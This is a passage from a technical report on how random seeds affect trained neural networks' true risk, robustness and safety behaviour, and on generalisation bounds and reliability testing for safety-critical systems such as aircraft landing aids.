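He divided the 10,000 test pictures into two halves. If a seed produces a better model, that model should do better than average on both. After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42%, and some seeds exceeded 95%. But the quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second, so their lead was mostly luck. The best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

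To explain this, Jordan proposes that training runs make **independent errors**, meaning that for any two test pictures, a run that gets one wrong is no more or less likely than other runs to get the other wrong. In one of his examples, 36.2% of runs classified the first picture correctly and 60.7% the second. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%.

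A run's test error then behaves like the average of *n* independent coin tosses, each with its own bias, and its variance across runs is

(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points after 64 epochs, and Jordan measured 0.149. Only the small excess can come from real differences between models. He turns this into an estimate of how much the true risk varies with the seed:

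Var_s(R(h_s)) ≈ n/(n − 1) · [ Var_s(test error) − (1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) ].

The estimated standard deviation of true risk across training runs is 0.033 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.034 for a standard ImageNet network. On this evidence, fully trained classifiers of this kind have practically the same true risk whatever the seed. Retraining many times and keeping the run with the best test score therefore mostly overfits the test set.

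For yes-or-no tasks, Jordan also derives a formula that estimates the variance of the test error across seeds from a single run. If the training recipe is calibrated and the true risk hardly varies, this variance is about e/(2n), where e is the error rate and n is the number of test examples. With a 1% error rate and 10,000 test pictures, the standard deviation is about 0.07 percentage points. The formula fitted 511 tasks that he made from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. It can't show that the true risk hardly varies, because it assumes this. Jordan (2024), the conference version of the paper under the same title, notes that calibration doesn't limit how much the true risk varies.

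Jordan himself reports exceptions. After only 4 epochs, the true risk had a standard deviation of 0.52 points. Doubling the step size from its best value increased the spread of test accuracy only slightly, from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but increased his estimate of the variance in true risk fivefold. A developer who looked only at the spread of test scores would have missed most of that change.

His formula also offers a quick check on other people's results. Whatever the individual εᵢ are, independent errors can't produce a standard deviation above √(e(1 − e)/n), where e is the average error rate. Any spread beyond this limit must come from correlated errors, which make some models worse than others on the test set as a whole. The table applies the limit to some of Coakley and Gundersen's results.

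| Network and data | Test pictures | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Most that independent errors could produce (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 91.19 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 92.05 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 93.56 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 67.94 | 1.41 | 0.47 |
| ResNet101, flowers | 1,020 | 81.00 | 1.78 | 1.23 |
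| ResNet101, aerial photographs | 420 | 90.07 | 1.03 | 1.46 |

Luck with the test pictures alone could explain three of the six spreads. But the 56-layer network's spread is two to three times the limit on both data sets, so some seeds did produce worse models. The shallower and deeper networks of the same design show no such effect on CIFAR-10. The 56-layer network may have needed a warm-up like the five-epoch one the researchers gave the 110-layer network, which had trouble getting started. Jordan's result holds for well-tuned training, and a developer can't assume that a given recipe is well tuned without repeating it.

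### Equal averages with different failures

Where Jordan's result holds, two models make about the same number of errors over the whole distribution. But one model's errors may still be more serious than the other's, or fall on different inputs.

The independence assumption is also more plausible for Jordan's data than for images from a runway camera. CIFAR-10 consists mostly of unrelated photographs. Jordan found only five pairs of test pictures that departed from independence by more than 2%, and the pictures in these pairs looked alike. In a runway test set, almost every frame resembles hundreds of others from the same landing approach, so a model that can't find the runway in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

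Jordan proves that the variance of the true risk across seeds equals the average covariance between errors on two randomly drawn inputs. This covariance is close to zero for unrelated photographs. Suppose instead that a system serves ten airports equally often, and each training run has a 2% chance, separately for each airport, of producing a model that fails on half the frames there. These failures add only 1 percentage point to the error averaged across runs. But 82% of runs have no such failures, while the other 18% have at least 5 percentage points of extra error. If the test set leaves out the airports where a model fails, that model may look as good as the others.

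### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on the held-out data, so neither the recipe nor the test determines which one the developer gets. Let h_s be the model trained with seed *s*, R_P the risk under the test distribution *P*, and R_Q the risk under other conditions *Q* that matter in use. Then R_P(h_s) is nearly the same for every seed, but R_Q(h_s) is not.

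The curve through seven points from earlier in this report is a simple case. The data left one number, *c*, undetermined, because changing *c* changes the curve everywhere except at the seven training positions. Testing the curve on new measurements at those positions, however many, gives every value of *c* the same score.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for this in practical systems, including ones that detect eye disease and skin conditions in photographs. They trained models that differed only in the random seed and scored nearly the same on ordinary test data. The models' scores varied more on stress tests, such as retinal photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

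Jordan's experiments support them on this point. He trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much their true risk varied on several kinds of picture. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 0.071 on the new test set that Recht and colleagues built to resemble the original. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same objects, it was 0.257, more than seven times the figure for ordinary pictures. Jordan calculates that about 50 runs would typically include two models more than a point apart on the drawings. He doesn't know why the seed matters more when the pictures differ from the training data.

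These numbers are still small. Recht and colleagues collected slightly harder pictures that lowered the accuracy of every ImageNet model by 11 points or more, so a change of conditions affects average accuracy far more than the choice of seed does. Underspecification is more serious when we care about a quantity that training did not optimize.

### Certified robustness across ten seeds

Robustness to small disturbances is such a quantity. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, published the experiment that bears most directly on it. A network is locally robust at an input x if no change of at most ε in any pixel alters its answer:

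for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all pixels i, h(x′) = h(x).

There are too many such changes to try them all, so a program called a verifier calculates bounds on the network's outputs over the whole set of changed pictures. If the bounds are too loose to be conclusive, it divides the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation for each. **Certified robustness** is the share of test inputs for which the verifier completes a proof.

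Le and Cao used MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, and a set of pictures of the surface of Mars from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The network sorts the Mars pictures by whether they show frost, and the researchers shrank them to 28 by 28 grey pixels. For each data set they trained ten four-layer networks with different seeds, and stopped each run once its test accuracy reached 99.4% for the digits or 84% for Mars. They then ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025, on the first 100 test pictures, with five minutes for each proof.

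Accuracy barely varied, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on Mars. The next table gives the results for certified robustness. Its second-to-last column uses the same limit on independent errors as above. For the last column, Le and Cao split the 100 pictures into halves and calculated how strongly the ten models' scores on one half correlated with their scores on the other.

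| Data and size of change (ε) | Mean certified (%) | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Most that independent outcomes could produce (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 3.9 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 5.0 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| Mars, 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 0.83 |
| Mars, 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 0.42 |
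| Mars, 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars, 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 0.46 |
| Mars, 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.58 |
| Mars, 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 4.9 | 0.73 |

On MNIST, the spread in certified robustness at ε = 0.007 was about 500 times the spread in accuracy, and the most and least robust of the ten models were 83 points apart. Chance in the choice of test pictures could produce a gap of at most 5 points, and models that did well on one half of the pictures also did well on the other. The models therefore differ consistently in robustness, even though they would score about the same on any accuracy test.

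The Mars results are much weaker evidence. At sizes from 0.0005 to 0.0008, the spread is hardly larger than independent outcomes could produce, and the two halves also correlate least. Le and Cao conclude from the low correlations that a lucky seed may not stay lucky on new pictures. A simpler explanation is that the models at those sizes differed too little for two sets of 50 pictures to detect. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.31 is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. The often-quoted 11.8 is the largest of six figures, and the other five lie between 4.9 and 6.3.

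Le and Cao compare their spreads with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest improvement in each paper was between 2.04 and 9.85 points, smaller than the largest spread on either data set. The comparison is a fair warning to researchers who train one model per method. But Le and Cao used ordinary training, while many of the 11 papers use training methods designed to make proofs succeed. Those methods may well reduce the variation between seeds, but Le and Cao didn't test this.

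Other limits affect how far the MNIST result reaches:

- Ten runs give only a rough standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the true value behind 28.9 could be as low as 20.
- The small spread in accuracy is partly a product of the design, because every run stopped at the same test accuracy.
- If the verifier runs out of time, the picture counts as not certified, although the network may be robust there. Some of the spread may therefore reflect how hard each network is to analyse.
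- Certified robustness falls steeply around these values of ε, from 82% at 0.006 to 22% at 0.008. A model that tolerates changes about 15% smaller than another can therefore score some 30 points lower.

The last point means that the models may differ only modestly in the size of disturbance they withstand. That difference can still matter if a requirement sets a fixed ε, because on these figures the model from one seed could meet it easily and the model from the next could miss it by a wide margin. Nobody has yet shown whether the same holds for networks as large as the runway system's, since proofs take much more computation as networks grow.

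Le and Cao reject the obvious remedy of keeping the most robust of the ten models, because it treats the seed as another setting to tune after testing. But their correlations suggest that this remedy would have worked on MNIST. A later part of this report discusses how much a lucky seed should count in approval decisions.

### Rare groups and single classes

Overall accuracy can also stay level while accuracy on one part of the data changes. According to Coakley and Gundersen, Pham and colleagues found that rounding and timing alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9 points, but accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4 points.

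Part of such a gap can be chance, because a single class has few test pictures. Pham and colleagues tested their largest network on 2,500 pictures, about 25 in each of 100 classes. If the 52.4-point gap comes from that network, it is a difference of about 13 pictures. Small test sets have the same effect in yes-or-no tasks, where the variance across seeds is e/(2n). With an error rate of 5%, the standard deviation is 0.16 points on 10,000 test pictures and 1.6 points on 100, even if all the models are equally good.

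Zhuang and colleagues trained networks on photographs of celebrities, where some groups of people are much rarer than others. Across runs that differed only in training randomness, overall accuracy hardly changed, but error rates for the under-represented groups varied much more. Some of this variation is probably due to the small number of photographs of those groups, but there is also reason to expect real differences between the networks. Feldman's work on rare examples suggests that a network has to learn a rare case from one or two pictures, which some runs may learn and others may not.

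An assessor can separate the two explanations by collecting more test pictures of the rare group, or by dividing the existing ones in half as Jordan did. All pictures from the same flight or patient would need to stay in the same half. Otherwise, a model that did well on one half by chance would tend to do well on related pictures in the other, and its luck would be mistaken for skill.

### Driving, trial-and-error learning and medical analysis

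Differences between models trained with different seeds can grow when a model's output affects its next input. Suppose a drive takes 100 decisions and any serious mistake ends it. A policy that makes a serious mistake on 0.1% of decisions completes 90% of drives, and one that does so on 0.2% completes 82%. A test on recorded images would show a difference of 0.1 percentage points.

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert driver and let them drive in a simulator. Networks with the same design and data but different seeds differed substantially in the share of drives they completed. Starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet reduced the variation. Because the tests used older driving policies in simulated towns, the results are weak evidence about current vehicles, but the same mechanism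 applies to any system whose outputs affect its later inputs.

In **reinforcement learning**, a system learns by trial and error from rewards. It also generates its own training data, which gives differences between runs another way to grow. An early difference changes what each run tries next and therefore what it learns from. Henderson and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages differed enough to look like results from two different algorithms.

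The medical example concerns data analysis rather than a device. *Don't Let Your Analysis Go to Seed* (Schader et al., 2024) studied methods that use machine learning to estimate the effect of a treatment or exposure. Changing only the random seed could change the estimate enough to support a different scientific conclusion. Averaging over many seeds largely removed the problem.

### Language models

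Language models usually train at length on general text and then go through shorter rounds of training, called **fine-tuning**, that adapt them to a task. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a model from 2018, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. The smaller model's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but he estimates that real differences between the resulting models had a standard deviation of only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, and accuracy could vary by more than 15 points. Nearly all of that variation was real, so it would have been worthwhile to rerun the training and choose the best model. Someone who had tested only the smaller model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the larger one, even though the two have the same basic design.

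Earlier research had shown that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues (2025) examined how often fine-tuned models give harmful answers. They found that how much fine-tuning weakened safety depended on seemingly unimportant details, including the random seed. A developer who fine-tunes a model once and runs one safety test may therefore get a result that a second run would contradict.

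The pretraining seed also matters. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that models pretrained on the same data with different seeds, then given the same safety training, differ noticeably in which harmful requests they refuse.

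## What can be guaranteed about errors on unseen data?

Nobody can compute a trained model's true risk, but a developer can place an upper limit on it, called a **generalisation bound**, that holds with a stated confidence. That confidence is always below 100%, because a lucky sample can make a bad model look good. The simplest bound needs only a test set that the developers kept out of training. Bounds computed from the training data use more sophisticated methods but are much looser for large networks. Neither kind can guarantee failure rates nearly as low as aviation requires.

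### A bound from an untouched test set

Suppose a frozen model answers *n* test inputs, each answer counts as right or wrong, and the inputs are independent draws from *P*. The errors then behave like heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin, where the chance of heads is the true risk R(h). **Hoeffding's inequality** limits how far the observed share of heads can stray from that chance:

Pr[ R(h) − R_test(h) > ε ] ≤ e^(−2nε²).

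Call the right-hand side δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R_test(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. The margin is √(3.0/20,000) = 0.012, or about 1.2 percentage points, so a model with a test error of 1% has a true risk of at most 2.2%. The formula includes nothing about the model, so a network with two million weights gets the same margin as a rule with one weight.

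Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs. With the same number of inputs, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% only widens the margin from 1.2 points to 2.6.

Hoeffding's inequality must hold for every error rate, including 50%, where the observed rate varies most by chance. At low error rates, a direct calculation gives a tighter bound. It finds the largest error rate at which a model would still have a 5% chance of making as few errors as this one did. For 100 errors in 10,000 inputs, that rate is about 1.18%, so the margin is 0.18 percentage points instead of Hoeffding's 1.2. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) point out in *Bound to Disagree* that no bound for right-or-wrong answers can be tighter, because this one computes the worst case exactly.

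### Choosing among 20 models

Now suppose the developers test 20 models on the same 10,000 inputs and keep the best. The 20 could be different designs, or one recipe run with 20 seeds. The top score is then partly luck, as explained earlier, and the **union bound** allows for that. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

Pr[ R(h) − R_test(h) > ε for at least one of the 20 ] ≤ 20 · e^(−2nε²).

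Setting the right-hand side to δ gives a margin of

√( ln(20/δ) / (2n) ) = √( 5.99 / 20,000 ) = 0.017,

or about 1.7 points. It covers all 20 models at once, so it holds whichever one the developers keep. Because the number of models sits inside a logarithm, even a million of them would only push the margin to 2.9 points.

But the developers have to fix the list before they see any scores. If a test result prompts them to build a new model, the count must include every model that any possible result might have prompted, and after a few rounds nobody can determine that number.

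### From 20 models to every possible network

A training run also picks a model by its score, in this case the training error, from all the networks the architecture can express. The union bound still applies, so we can try it on the runway network, treating each outline as either right or wrong.

The network has 2.25 million weights. At 32 bits each, that is 72 million bits, so there are 2^72,000,000 possible networks, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 50 million. With 170,000 training images, the margin is √(50,000,000/340,000), or about 12, which is 1,200 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so this bound rules out nothing. Researchers call such a bound **vacuous**, a term some also use for bounds that rule out nothing worse than guessing. Reducing the margin to 100 percentage points would take about 25 million independent images. The 100 million samples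 that the developers made by cropping and rotating don't count as independent, because they come from the same pictures.

The bounds that follow are all attempts to replace that 50 million with something smaller. Most of the formulas appear in Shawe-Taylor and Rivasplata's tutorial *Statistical Learning Theory* (2018).

### Measures of what a class of models can fit

The **VC dimension**, which takes its name from Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split three points in a plane in all eight ways, provided the points don't lie in a row. They can't do it for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. If *d* is the VC dimension, then with probability at least 1 − δ every model in the class satisfies

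R(h) − R_train(h) ≤ √( (8d/n) · ln(2en/d) + (8/n) · ln(4/δ) ),

where e is 2.718. Even for straight lines and 10,000 examples, this comes to 16 points. It is loose partly because it has to hold for every data distribution, including the most awkward one.

A neural network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of weights, so the VC bound is vacuous for a network with more weights than training examples. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) observe in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that, for the MNIST digits, a first layer of only 72 units already has more weights than there are training examples.

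**Rademacher complexity** measures flexibility on the training inputs at hand instead of the worst inputs imaginable. Toss a fair coin for each example, giving σᵢ = +1 or −1, and look for the model whose errors line up best with the tosses:

Rad = E[ max over h of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ · ℓᵢ(h) ],

where ℓᵢ(h) is 1 if *h* gets example *i* wrong and 0 if not. The bound is

R(h) − R_train(h) ≤ 2 · Rad + 3 · √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

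If the class contains a single model, the tosses cancel on average and Rad is zero. If the class can instead fit any labels, it contains a network that is wrong exactly where the coin came up +1 and right everywhere else. Half the tosses are +1, so Rad is 1/2, and the first term alone is 100 percentage points. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with random labels, ordinary image classifiers came very close to this case.

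One way around this is to consider only networks with small weights, which gives norm-based bounds. But ordinary training for classification tends to make the weights large. Bazinet and colleagues computed a norm-based bound for a CIFAR-10 classifier and got an upper limit on the error of 3.8 × 10²¹ per cent.

### Measuring the training procedure

**Algorithmic stability** sets the class of models aside and looks at the procedure. Replace one training example, retrain, and compare the two models' errors on the example that left. On average over data sets, the difference is exactly the generalisation gap. To the new model the departed example is as good as fresh, so its error there is a fair sample of the true risk, while the old model's error on the same example is part of its training error. (Feldman's memorisation score makes nearly the same comparison.)

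To get a bound that holds with high confidence, we need something stricter. Suppose that replacing any one example changes the loss on any input by at most β, with losses between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) − R_train(h) ≤ β + (2nβ + 1) · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 examples and β = 1/n, the margin is 3.7 points. With β = 1/√n, it is 247 points. So β has to shrink roughly as fast as 1/n, which is a demanding requirement.

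Some simple methods achieve this, such as linear models with weight decay. For networks, the proofs need conditions that aren't met in practice. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Tuci, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) reports that in known results for training in small random steps, β grows with the number of steps, even when the error surface is a simple bowl. For other surfaces, the results require step sizes that shrink at least as fast as 1/k at step *k*. Developers rarely shrink them that quickly.

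Training randomness makes it even harder to guarantee anything about errors on unseen data. Even a one-bit change leads to an unrelated model, so individual runs are not stable in any useful sense. Researchers therefore average the loss over random seeds before they compare the two data sets. Those averages may well be close, but the resulting guarantee applies to the average run, not to the particular model installed on an aircraft.

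Tuci and colleagues extend the idea to every set of weights that a run passes through, which suits developers who choose the stopping point after the run. Their bound adds a stability term to the Rademacher complexity of only those weights. Under favourable conditions, the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of examples, so halving it takes eight times as much data. It also holds only on average over data sets and seeds.

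### PAC-Bayes and short descriptions

The union bound applies the same penalty to every candidate model. **PAC-Bayes** bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") let the penalty vary between models. Before seeing the data, the developer assigns each possible model a prior probability, with the probabilities summing to 1. If training selects a model h with prior probability π(h), the term ln(number of models) becomes ln(1/π(h)). The bound is valid for any such prior, but it is loose if the prior gives h a low probability.

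A popular choice of prior gives high probability to models with short descriptions. A model that compresses to *C* bits then has a penalty of about C · ln 2. For the runway network, a margin of 5 points would require compressing the model from 72 million bits to roughly 1,200, the size of 150 characters of text.

The general form covers a whole distribution *Q* over weights, with a prior distribution Q₀:

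R(Q) ≤ R_train(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln((n+1)/δ)) / (2n) ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training moved *Q* from Q₀ and is zero if it didn't move. In a large network, almost every weight moves a little and the contributions add up, so the bound is usually vacuous unless researchers take specific steps to keep KL small.

Dziugaite and Roy computed what appear to be the first useful error bounds for networks with more weights than training examples. They trained networks in the ordinary way on 55,000 MNIST images to distinguish digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Then they replaced each weight with a bell curve around its trained value and adjusted the centres and widths to make the bound as small as possible. Wide curves help lower the bound because a weight that can vary without harm can be specified less precisely. They centred the prior on the random starting weights,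 which is allowed because those weights don't depend on the data.

| Network | Weights | Upper limit on VC dimension | Test error of randomised network (%) | PAC-Bayes bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 26 million | 3.4 | 16.1 |
| Two layers of 300 | 326,000 | 26 million | 3.4 | 17.0 |
| Two layers of 1,200 | 2.4 million | 187 million | 3.5 | 22.3 |
| One layer of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 26 million | 50.3 | vacuous |

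The bound hardly grows with the size of the network, and it is vacuous on random labels, as it should be. This was a real advance in explaining why networks generalise. The bound is weaker as a guarantee for a product because its limit is about five times the actual error, whereas a bound from held-out pictures came to around 3%. It also applies to a network that draws fresh random weights for every input, which would be undesirable in a landing system.

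### Training-data bounds in 2026

Bazinet and colleagues found a way to bound an ordinary frozen network. They train a second, simpler model for which good bounds exist, and then count how often the two disagree on pictures without labels. If *f* is the network of interest and *h* the simple surrogate, then

R(f) ≤ R(h) + Pr[ f(x) ≠ h(x) ],

since *f* can only be wrong where *h* is wrong or where the two differ. They bound both terms on the right from data. The table gives their limits on the error rate, at 99% confidence.

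| Method | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured test error | 0.50 | 5.84 |
| Norm-based bound | 3.1 × 10⁸ | 3.8 × 10²¹ |
| Bound from dividing up the input space | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Surrogate with PAC-Bayes bound | 4.8 | 28.1 |
| Surrogate with short description | 3.5 | 35.1 |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.8 | 17.4 |

The best row is in effect a test-set bound, because a surrogate that learned from a random part of the training data can be tested on the rest. The two rows above it are similar. For these, the researchers first trained the surrogate on 20% to 70% of the data without any bound, then refined it on the remainder. For the surrogate with a short description, the refinement took up only 30 or 40 bytes. On CIFAR-10 it barely improved that model, if at all, so the remaining data mostly served as a test.

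The researchers set aside about 10,000 pictures per data set to count disagreements. If they had used the labels on those pictures, the direct calculation would have given limits of about 0.7% and 6.4% at the same error rates.

*Bound to Disagree* is more interesting for comparing two models that are both too large to bound. The difference between their true risks can't exceed their disagreement rate, which can be measured without labels. Bazinet and colleagues compressed two language models to 4 bits per weight and guaranteed that the error rate changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. A developer could make the same check after moving a network to onboard hardware. The check is less useful after retraining, because two runs of the same training recipe often disagree on 10% of inputs even when, by Jordan's estimate, their true risks differ by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

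*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports upper limits of 8.8% to 9.4% on the test error of MNIST networks with up to 4.2 million weights. These limits are about ten times the measured test error of 0.8% to 1.0%, but they do not depend on the number of weights. According to the paper, classical PAC-Bayes bounds exceed 100% at around 100,000 weights.

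### Language models

Language models add two complications. In training, they give a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one) rather than a right-or-wrong answer, and the tokens in a document are far from independent. The usual loss is measured in bits. A model that gave the actual next token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits, and any bound below that counts as non-vacuous.

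The first generalization bounds for large language models treated whole documents as the independent examples. There were so few documents that the models had to be compressed drastically, and the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead, using a version of Hoeffding's inequality for sequences in which each step may depend on everything before it. With 1.2 trillion tokens, this gives non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B. A rough calculation shows why this works. At 2 bits per weight, 70 billion weights take 140 billion bits, and √(140 billion × 0.69 / 2.4 trillion) is 0.2. Multiplied by a loss range of 15 bits or more, that gives a margin of at least 3 bits per token.

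In exchange, the guarantee is narrower. It covers hypothetical new draws of the next token after contexts that occurred in the training text, but not new contexts.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tighten the margin by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. In their worked example, with 20 training tokens per weight, the margin is about 2.6 bits on top of a training loss of 2.9. The part that depends on this variation shrinks as models grow, so their theory predicts smaller gaps for larger models. They acknowledge that predicting natural text well may be less relevant than the quality of what a model writes.

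A non-vacuous bound can still be very loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives an upper bound of 14.84 bits on the loss of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Random guessing would give a loss of 15.62 bits, and the model's measured loss is 7.37. With 32,000 calibration tokens instead of 200,000, the bound rises to 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing.

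The most practical result so far concerns fine-tuning. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) start from an existing model with 4 billion weights, so the bound only has to account for their changes to it. They fine-tune the model freely by trial and error on questions with checkable answers. Then they train a tiny set of adjustments to imitate the result, and round each adjustment to one of five values. The compressed version keeps 84% to 97% of the performance. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's.

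These bounds are good for ones computed from training data, but they required between 440,000 and 2.5 million questions per subject. Zhu and colleagues estimated the accuracy on a sample of 4,096 training questions. By Hoeffding's inequality, 4,096 questions not used in training would have given a margin of 1.9 points without any compression.

A clean test set gives an assessor a better error bound than anything computed from training data, usually by a wide margin. Training-data bounds are useful when labelled data are too scarce to hold any back, and they help researchers understand generalisation. Kaindl and Kramer proposed in 2020 using such bounds in hazard analysis, so that a limit on a network's error rate would count towards the limit on how often the whole system may cause a hazard. The proposal makes sense, but the bound used should come from a test set.

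### The rule of three

A margin of a point or two is no help if failures have to be rare. When a model makes no errors at all in testing, the direct calculation takes one line. If each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

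This is the **rule of three**. Ten thousand trials without a failure limit the failure rate to 0.03%, which is about 40 times tighter than the limit from Hoeffding's inequality. One failure raises the limit to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. For small *n*, the exact formula gives a slightly lower limit than 3/n. If all eighteen Florida approaches had gone without a failure, it would limit the failure rate to about 15% per approach.

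For continuous operation with a constant failure rate λ, the chance of no failure in *T* hours is e^(−λT), so the 95% upper confidence limit on λ after *T* hours without a failure is about 3/*T*. A common target for the most serious failures in aviation is one per billion hours. Showing at 95% confidence that a system meets this target takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying continuously would need 342 years, and strictly speaking, any change to the software during that time would require restarting the test.

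Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, drew the obvious conclusion about testing and then went through the ways around it. One is to extrapolate from the times between failures as developers find and fix faults, but this needs far too much testing as well. Another is to run several independently written programs and multiply their failure probabilities. That assumes they fail independently, and checking the assumption at such low rates takes as much testing as the original claim. (Redundancy among networks is a matter for the next part.)

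Simulation eases the shortage of flight hours. Suppose a camera system processes ten frames for each second of flight and needs 5 milliseconds per frame, so it can run at 20 times real speed. Then 10,000 computers could simulate 3 billion hours in less than two years, leaving aside the work of generating the pictures. But the resulting limit on the failure rate would apply only to simulated flight. If the simulator omits a condition that occurs once in a hundred million hours, and the network fails in it, the real failure rate is ten times the target and no amount of simulation will reveal it.

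### Starting from other evidence

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts from a prior belief and updates it with the evidence. Take an assessor who has no idea what the failure rate is, and treats all values of λ as equally plausible. After *T* hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *s* hours is

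T / (T + s).

When s = T, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure justify only 50% confidence that the next thousand will also be free of failures. To be much more confident, the assessor must have believed before the test that the failure rate was very low. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible grounds for that belief, including good development practice and experience with earlier products, and found none strong enough to support a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

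Later researchers asked how much a modest prior belief can contribute. Bayesian results are often very sensitive to the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can justify in detail. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) therefore requires only one or two statements from the assessor and assumes the least favourable prior consistent with them. This approach is now called **conservative Bayesian inference**.

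Suppose that, after reviewing the design and its development, the assessor is prepared to say only that with probability θ the system has no dangerous fault at all. To claim that the failure rate is below a target λ*, the least favourable prior puts the remaining probability, 1 − θ, just above λ*. Systems there miss the target but are the hardest to expose by testing. After *T* hours without a failure, the confidence that the target holds is at least

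θ / ( θ + (1 − θ) · e^(−λ*T) ).

With θ = 0.9 and a target of one failure in a billion hours, the confidence reaches 95% after about 750 million hours. With θ = 0.5 it takes 2.9 billion hours, about the same as the rule of three requires. Even a million hours, already a large test programme, raises the confidence at θ = 0.9 only from 90% to 90.01%, so nearly all of it comes from the prior.

The method does better when the claim is about the chance of getting through a further period of service without failure, which Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) considered in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*. The table compares the worst case for θ = 0.9 with the result for the assessor who started from ignorance.

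| Further service without failure | Starting from ignorance (%) | At least, with θ = 0.9 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As long as the test (T) | 50 | 97.4 |
| Ten times as long | 9 | 92.7 |
| Any length | 0 | 90 |

This suits a cautious introduction, in which a small fleet builds up experience before a larger one flies. If the system has a fault, early service is likely to reveal it unless failures are rare.

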